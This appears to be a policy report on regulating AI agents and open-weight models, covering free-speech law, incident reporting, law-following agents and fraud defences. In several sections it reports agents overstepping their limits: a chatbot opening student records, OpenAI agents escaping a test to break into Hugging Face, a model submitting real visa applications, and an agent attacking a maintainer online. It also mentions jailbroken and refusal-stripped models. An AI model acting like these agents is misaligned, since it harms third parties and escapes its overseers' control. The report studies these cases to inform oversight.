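The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission to publish. It is unclear whether the amendment covers model weights. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999 that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court withdrew the ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the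 rules before the rehearing took place. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

That reasoning applies less well to weights. A programmer can read encryption code to learn how the method works, but people don't read a model's billions of numbers to learn its developer's ideas. A government lawyer would argue that weights are more like a machine than a book. The developer's lawyer could answer that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that a model's answers reflect choices its developer made in training.

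The government might be able to regulate weights even if courts treated them as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A law aimed at a model's tested ability to break into computers would be more likely to survive in court than one aimed at the opinions the model expresses. Harmful manipulation, one of DeepSeek's four risks, would be the hardest to regulate in the United States, because much protected speech is meant to persuade.

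Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests that lawmakers build First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and bear the burden of proof there, and the court had to rule promptly. For Heron, the regulator might have 60 days to test the weights, after which it would have to either let DeepSeek publish or persuade a judge to block the release. The deadline would protect developers from an agency that never answered, but a complicated test may take longer than 60 days.

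A foreign developer working abroad has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have some right to receive foreign publications. The Supreme Court recognised this right in 1965, when it struck down a law restricting mail that contained communist propaganda. Users in the United States could therefore challenge an American ban on downloading DeepSeek's models.

### Countries that rely on other people's models

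An American law would not directly bind most of the leading developers of open-weight models. *Red Lines*, an American assessment of Chinese AI from June 2026, counted at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable open-weight models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that even Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, now publishes some of its best. If only American companies had to stop publishing, operators would use Chinese models instead. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests that found those models much easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones, so a one-sided restriction could leave honest operators less safe.

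The Chinese government may restrict releases for its own reasons. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release. In October, CNAS's commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* discussed draft Chinese export controls as a possible sign that Beijing was changing its long-standing support for open weights.

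Restrictions on open-weight models matter to countries that have no leading AI company and hope open weights will give them some independence. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't have to worry that a foreign company will raise the price or switch it off, a risk Anthropic's customers learned about in June. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' AI usage through programming interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, but the worry about concentration is reasonable.

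Downloaded weights give a country only partial independence. It can keep the copy it has but can't make the foreign developer publish the next one. CFG warns that Europe would exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. An essay on the website Lawfare likens this to dependence on China's subsidised telecom networks, where Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain bargaining power. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists six national model projects built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral, including Poland's PLLuM and Bulgaria's BgGPT. If Mistral stopped publishing, such projects would have to find another base, train their own or keep using an ageing one.

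Sovereignty is therefore a serious argument against a permanent ban by the two countries with the leading developers, but a less persuasive one against a delay for testing. After a six-month delay, a Polish ministry would still get the model and would know more about its dangers.

### Agents already in use

Restricting new releases would not stop existing agents. An operator with a copy of an open-weight model on a home computer could keep running it, and so could anyone who got the file from a friend. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers et al., 2026) asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented at all. Enforcing a ban on models that people have already downloaded would require searching private computers, which no democratic government is likely to attempt on the necessary scale.

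Agents that use open-weight models on rented servers would be easier to regulate. A government could forbid cloud companies to host particular models, and most large companies would obey, though some people running agents would move them to servers abroad or to their own hardware.

The effect of restricting releases would grow with time, but more for some kinds of misuse than others. A hacking agent depends on weaknesses that defenders are trying to repair, often with newer models, so one that can't be upgraded should gradually become less useful. Fraud doesn't become outdated in the same way, because lonely or hurried people remain about as easy to deceive, so the models that fraudsters already have may be good enough for a long time. Small models are also improving, and a restriction limited to the most capable models would not stop their release.

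The case for restriction is therefore strongest for the few future models that would be the first downloadable ones able to break into well-defended systems or help substantially with biological weapons. Delaying their release while independent evaluators test the bare weights seems worthwhile. The delay would work far better if the American and Chinese governments both required it, since otherwise a developer in one country could release capabilities that the other country had held back. It would do almost nothing to stop someone from running an agent at home that sends false payment reminders.

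## How could technical controls be joined to institutions and law?

A log does little good if nobody has to act on it, and operators can switch off a control that no rule requires. Several proposals therefore join technical controls to duties and laws. A particular person or organisation would have to act on a technical signal, such as a failed identity check or an odd log entry, and legal rules would give operators a reason to keep the controls on.

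British banking already partly joins technical controls to law. When a customer pays someone new, most banks check whether the name entered matches the name on the receiving account, and warn the customer if it doesn't. Since October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse most people tricked into paying a fraudster, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so a bank that let its checks lapse would lose its own money.

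Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, go further and make the decision enforce itself. The people an agent affects would vote for or against it by contributing units of a special currency. If it had enough support, its chips would receive a signed licence to run for a limited time, and without a licence they would stop. The model adds up the contributions c on each side as

support = (√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²

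Suppose a town uses an agent to plan the routes of its bin lorries. Five residents contribute 4 units each in favour, and a haulage firm contributes 36 against. If contributions were simply added, the firm would win by 36 to 20. The formula instead adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. This gives the residents (5 × 2)² = 100 and the firm 6² = 36, so the agent runs, because the number of supporters counts for more than their wealth. Net support also determines how much computing power the licence allows, up to a safety limit that voters can't raise. Operators would have a reason to accept the licence because their liability would be limited if they stayed within it.

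Chandra and colleagues intend this mathematical model for agents that affect a definable group of people in reversible ways. They leave open how to stop an agent from manipulating the voters. The model would do little against fraud, because victims don't know they belong to the affected group until they have lost money. Gaming cards that people already own also run without a licence.

### Institutions for a society of agents

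Ruan starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that a lasting society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, settle conflicts between its members and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these functions into four and arrives at sixteen institutions that agents on the open internet would need. They include a certifier of skills, a constitution that software can interpret, a membership system and a court.

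The ClawHavoc attack put 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, where anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish skills. OpenClaw's developers responded with malware scans and hid the bad skills, but the attacker lost nothing. Under Ruan's design, a publisher would have a lasting cryptographic identity and put down a deposit. If a scan found malicious code, the penalty could be a warning, slower service, suspension, removal or loss of the deposit. The publisher could appeal to arbitrators under human oversight, and the incident would also prompt a review of the constitution.

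The right deposit would be hard to set. At $10 a skill, ClawHavoc would have cost the attacker $11,840, which a criminal group might accept as a business expense. A $1,000 deposit would have raised that to nearly $1.2 million, but few volunteers would put down $1,000 to publish a free recipe planner.

Ruan wants the OpenClaw Foundation to organise the drafting of the constitution, and national AI safety institutes and regulators to supply standards for monitoring how agents behave. A small fee on skills and agent payments could fund the work, which Ruan thinks could begin on $1 million to $5 million a year.

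Ruan asked 64 yes-or-no questions about OpenClaw and the projects around it to see how much of this already existed. As of March 2026, the answer to 12 of them was yes. Nine of the sixteen institutions had some technical infrastructure and three had a working mechanism, but none formally coordinated with another or rested on written principles. The foundation was not yet operating, so the score would probably be a little higher now. Two people who scored the questions independently mostly agreed, which suggests that the scoring is consistent but doesn't show that agents need all sixteen institutions. Ruan describes the framework as a way of organising the problem, not a claim that evidence could refute.

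Nobody has built the whole design. The closest evidence Ruan cites is an experiment by Pierucci and others, in which a system that enforced rules from outside the models reduced collusion between agents where prohibitions in the prompt had failed. Ruan warns that building only some of the institutions could be worse than building none. For example, a membership system without a court could exclude people and leave them no way to appeal.

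The design is weakest against operators who mean harm. Ruan would expel them and use lasting identities to stop them from rejoining. That could work against someone who wants to publish on ClawHub, but a fraudster can text pensioners without being a member.

### Reporting near misses by a legal deadline

August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes an audit of a university chatbot that was supposed to answer only general questions, such as those about the academic calendar. It began opening students' personal records, though it did nothing further with them. The engineers noticed this in the access logs and fixed it. Nobody had a duty to record the incident, and outsiders know about it only because the university chose to hire an auditor.

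August calls this a near miss. The EU's AI Act would not have required a report, because the chatbot was not a high-risk system and caused no harm. August proposes three legal duties for developers: to register the most capable models before deployment, to report incidents by a fixed deadline, and to give independent auditors access to their testing environments as well as their released products.

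Some deadlines for reporting incidents already exist. California's law on advanced models, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours. But these deadlines apply only to incidents that the law covers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the model repository. According to August, teams inside OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, points out that California officials said the break-in didn't meet the state's threshold for a report. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation or require the company to share the lessons with other developers.

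Companies may also be unsure what they have to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a registry of software packages. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian Medicare breach. LawAI thinks this uncertainty about what must be reported may be part of the reason.

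The United States government began asking developers for more disclosure in October, after a case that Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic had given a model a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. Anthropic reported this itself. A new White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a way to do it. The next day, three federal agencies published advice on handling incidents, but following it is voluntary. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

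GovAI wants to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of serious cases, rules on what data developers must keep, and checks that companies fix what went wrong. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI likewise says voluntary reporting is not enough and wants a power to investigate before the next major incident.

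A duty to report can give companies a reason not to look for problems, so GovAI also suggests trying a safe harbour for those that report early and candidly. American aviation has had something similar since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

These measures work best for companies that can see what their models do. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that the developer of an open-weight model often can't observe incidents. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that someone could use downloadable models to run a worm that changes its method of attack as it moves between devices. The developer of such a model would receive no requests that might reveal the attack. New York's law also defines the models it covers by the money and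 computing power used to train them, which are weak indicators of the risk from an agent. Matias and Zhang would instead consider an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, and collect reports from everyone involved in deploying it.

For OpenClaw, that chain could include ClawHub, cloud hosts and operators. Matias and Zhang also want to make reporting easier, and a harness could offer a button that sends a short report with private messages removed. Someone whose agent had just deleted their inbox might well use it, but a fraudster would not report an agent that was working as intended.

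### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building legal compliance into the agent. A law-following agent would refuse unlawful orders and would not use unlawful means to carry out lawful ones. In the earlier example, the retired man's request to recover his deposit was lawful, but a law-following agent would not have invented a criminal conviction to put pressure on the builder.

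The idea of law-following AI comes partly from the law of agency. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, explains that human agents have their own duty to obey the law, so that whoever gives the orders can't profit by pushing harm onto others. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's group prefers law to a company's own ethical code because legislatures and courts have more legitimacy and courts can settle disputes about what the law means.

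A legislature could put duties on people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents. It might require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, or make people liable for knowingly using an agent that doesn't. If an agent broke the law, a court could treat choosing that agent as negligence, and a regulator could impose a penalty even if nobody was harmed. A stricter system would require an agent to pass a test before deployment.

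O'Keefe and colleagues most strongly favor testing AI agents used by governments, because officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits. They are unsure what to require of private developers in advance. One milder option is to make developers disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents follow them. The proposal is mainly about future agents as competent as human experts, rather than the agents people run at home today.

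People may not want an agent that follows every law to the letter. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that drivers resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support. A parent might feel the same about an agent that refused, on copyright grounds, to send another family a scanned textbook page. Some workshop participants also worried that treating the agent as having legal duties would draw attention away from its developer.

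It may also not be enough for agents to obey existing laws. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. For example, one person can ask a shop for a discount, but a million agents asking every hour could bring its customer service to a halt.

Researchers have begun to test whether agents obey the law, which is necessary before anyone can set a pass mark. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gives agents harmless requests and checks whether the details of their tool calls would break EU law. It does not cover tasks with several dependent steps, so it could miss an agent that lawfully reads a customer file and then unlawfully emails it. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) presents a benchmark that follows the whole task and puts agents under pressure to break a rule to finish. Neither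 benchmark can measure whether a legal duty would make developers build better agents.

Open-weight models pose a more basic problem because someone with the weights can train away an agent's tendency to obey the law, just as they can its refusals. The duty not to possess an agent without that tendency is meant to address this, but O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their colleagues warn that strict limits on possession could create new risks.

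### Rules in the communities that agents join

Communities can make rules much faster than legislatures. Matplotlib, for example, requires a human to take responsibility for new code, which let Scott Shambaugh close MJ Rathbun's request without a long argument about its quality.

In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 50 software projects on GitHub. General rules for contributors were common, but rules about AI were patchy, and none of the projects had a complete system for matching the evidence and review a change needed to its risk.

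One proposal is a manifest, a file in which a software project sets out its rules for people and agents. Suppose an agent offers to change the code that checks passwords. The manifest might mark that code as high-risk and require test results and a named person who accepts responsibility. The agent would prepare the evidence, the person would confirm it, and the system would flag anything missing. A maintainer would still decide whether to accept the change.

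In a trial with 15 reviewers, those using the manifest's materials identified the exact risk label in 37 of 38 cases, compared with 15 of 37 without them. They also rated their support 6.14 out of 7, compared with 3.27 without the materials. Another 15 people used agents to prepare 45 contributions, and 41 passed a strict check of their structure. These results are encouraging for maintainers who are short of time. However, the trial tested whether reviewers could find the right information, so it doesn't show how many harmful changes a manifest would keep out.

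A community can also enforce its rules only within its own project. Maintainers can reject a change and ban an account, but Matplotlib's rule could not stop the agent from attacking Shambaugh on a blog.

| Design | Who acts | On what evidence | With what power | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan's institutions | The foundation, regulators and arbitrators | Identities, audit trails and monitoring | Warnings, suspension, expulsion and loss of a deposit | An assessment of what exists, but no working version |
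| August's three duties | Developers and independent auditors | Incident records and access to tests | A legal duty to register, report and admit auditors | Narrower reporting laws exist, and some recent incidents fell outside them |
| Law-following agents | Developers first, then courts and regulators | Tests before deployment and conduct afterwards | Refusal by the agent, and liability or penalties for people | Benchmarks of agents' behaviour |
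| A project's manifest | Contributors and maintainers | Test results and a named person | Rejection of the contribution | Two small trials |

### One fraud, followed twice

No country has all the parts of a system that joins technical controls to institutions and law, but we can imagine one and follow a fraud through it. Suppose a man in Leeds plans to message 400 parents, pretending to be a daughter who has a new phone number and needs a plumber's bill paid. He runs the agent OpenClaw with a hosted model, and has registered the agent with an issuer that checked his passport.

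He asks the model to write the message. A law-following model would refuse if he explained the plan, but he says the message is a real one to his own mother, so the model writes it. The provider keeps a record of the request.

The messaging platform requires a credential from any account that writes to more than 50 strangers in a day. The agent presents a valid one, so the requirement does not stop the fraud, but it gives the platform a way to trace the fraudster.

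After 60 messages, several recipients have complained and the platform suspends the account. Once it does, the law requires the platform to alert the receiving bank at once and report to the fraud authority within 24 hours. Two parents have already paid £600 each, and the bank freezes the £1,200.

The authority obtains a court order for the man's name. The provider hands over his requests, which include a different version of the message for each of 30 "mothers". That is strong evidence of intent, and he could not delete it. A court convicts him, the parents get their money back, and the issuer revokes his credential.

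In the second attempt, the man is more careful and does not register his agent. He runs it on a gaming computer, using a downloaded model that someone has modified to stop it refusing requests. He buys ten messaging accounts from strangers and pays a student for the use of a bank account.

| Link | What happens in the second attempt | Does the link hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The model writes whatever he asks, on his own machine | Broken. No provider can refuse him or keep a record |
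| Identity check | Each account writes to only 40 people and looks like a person typing | Broken. The platform never asks for a credential |
| Platform block | Recipients complain, and the platform closes the accounts one at a time | Weakened. More messages arrive first |
| Report | The platform and the bank report what they know | Weakened. The report contains no credential and names no model provider |
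| Investigation | The records lead to the student and the people who sold the accounts | Weakened. The police need another clue to reach him |
| Sanction | The bank freezes what is left, and the student may face charges | Broken, unless the police find him. He keeps the agent |

In the second attempt, if one recipient in 30 pays and the platform closes each account after 30 messages, ten parents lose a total of £6,000. The safeguards that still work, even partly, depend on the recipients, the platform and the bank, and none of them needs to know that an agent wrote the messages.

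### Hardening the targets

Another approach is to make fraud and hacking less likely to succeed, whether a person or an AI agent attempts them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. In the earlier *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made resilience their main answer to catastrophic risks. They argued that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make matters worse if AI turned out to resemble past technologies.

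In the second fraud, a day's delay on payments to new accounts could have let the bank return £4,800 of the £6,000, if complaints had reached it while eight of the ten payments were still waiting. The delay would also hold up people who need to pay a real plumber on the spot, which is a good reason to delay only unusual payments.

A call-back check costs even less. Before paying, the mother calls her daughter on the old number, not the one in the message. This works however well the agent writes or imitates the daughter's voice.

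Good evidence supports a similar check on online accounts. Google reported in 2019 that asking users to confirm a suspicious login on their phone blocked 99% of bulk phishing attacks and 90% of targeted ones. The check protects an account against a thief, but it wouldn't have helped the ten parents, who made the payments themselves.

Evidence on payments is harder to interpret. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, British losses to this kind of fraud fell from £583 million in 2021 to £451 million in 2024. The reimbursement rule came too late to explain most of the fall. Banks were also introducing name checks, warnings and other measures during those years, so we can't tell how much each measure contributed.

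Public warnings can work, at least for a while. Burke, Kieffer, Mottola and Perez-Arce found in online experiments that a few minutes of education made people less susceptible to investment fraud, and that the effect could last six months with a reminder. But the participants were judging made-up offers, and a warning may be harder to remember when your daughter seems to be in trouble.

Faster patching protects computers as these measures protect people, because a worm can't use a flaw that has been fixed, whether the model behind the worm is hosted or local. In 2021 the US government began publishing a list of software flaws that attackers were known to be using, and ordered federal agencies to fix each one by a set date. The order joins technical evidence to law, since evidence of an attack triggers a duty to repair. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, later found that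 federal agencies met the deadlines more often than other organisations did. Agencies may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a deadline helps.

Resilience doesn't help with every kind of harm. Delaying payments or patching software, for example, would not have helped Shambaugh. Resilience can also leave victims feeling that they should have been more careful, which is one reason to put the duties on banks and platforms as far as possible.

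### What a joined system would cost

The first fraud ended well because the provider, platform, bank and issuer had all kept records that they could combine. They would keep the same kinds of records about honest people, which would add to the privacy risks of agent identifiers. The platform could limit this by leaving names out of its reports. But investigators need developers to preserve evidence, as GovAI argues, and that evidence could leak. The law should therefore set a date for deleting records as well as a duty to keep them.

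New York's threshold, which is based on training costs, spares small developers but also misses the agents they build. The criteria that Matias and Zhang prefer would have covered OpenClaw when it was still a weekend project, because it was autonomous and had powerful tools from the start. A compromise would start with a light duty, such as passing on serious complaints, and add registration and audits only when a harness has many users or earns money. A new program could still have little supervision for a period after it became popular, and OpenClaw became popular within weeks.

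Regulators would also need staff to read the reports. August writes that by late September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. If a regulator received 20,000 reports a year and spent two hours on each, it would need 40,000 hours, or about 24 full-time staff, nearly a fifth of the number the EU's AI Office had in late 2025. Software could sort the reports so that investigators could concentrate on the worst. Independent auditors could do some of the work, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may get a lenient one. Matias and Zhang therefore want strong standards on conflicts of interest.

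Critics can also object that all these rules bind only people who choose to comply, and the second fraud largely supports that objection. But many of the recorded failures involved people or companies who would probably have complied, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the university with the chatbot. Duties on banks and platforms also reach some criminals who ignore the rules, because a fraudster has to contact the victim and collect the money somehow.
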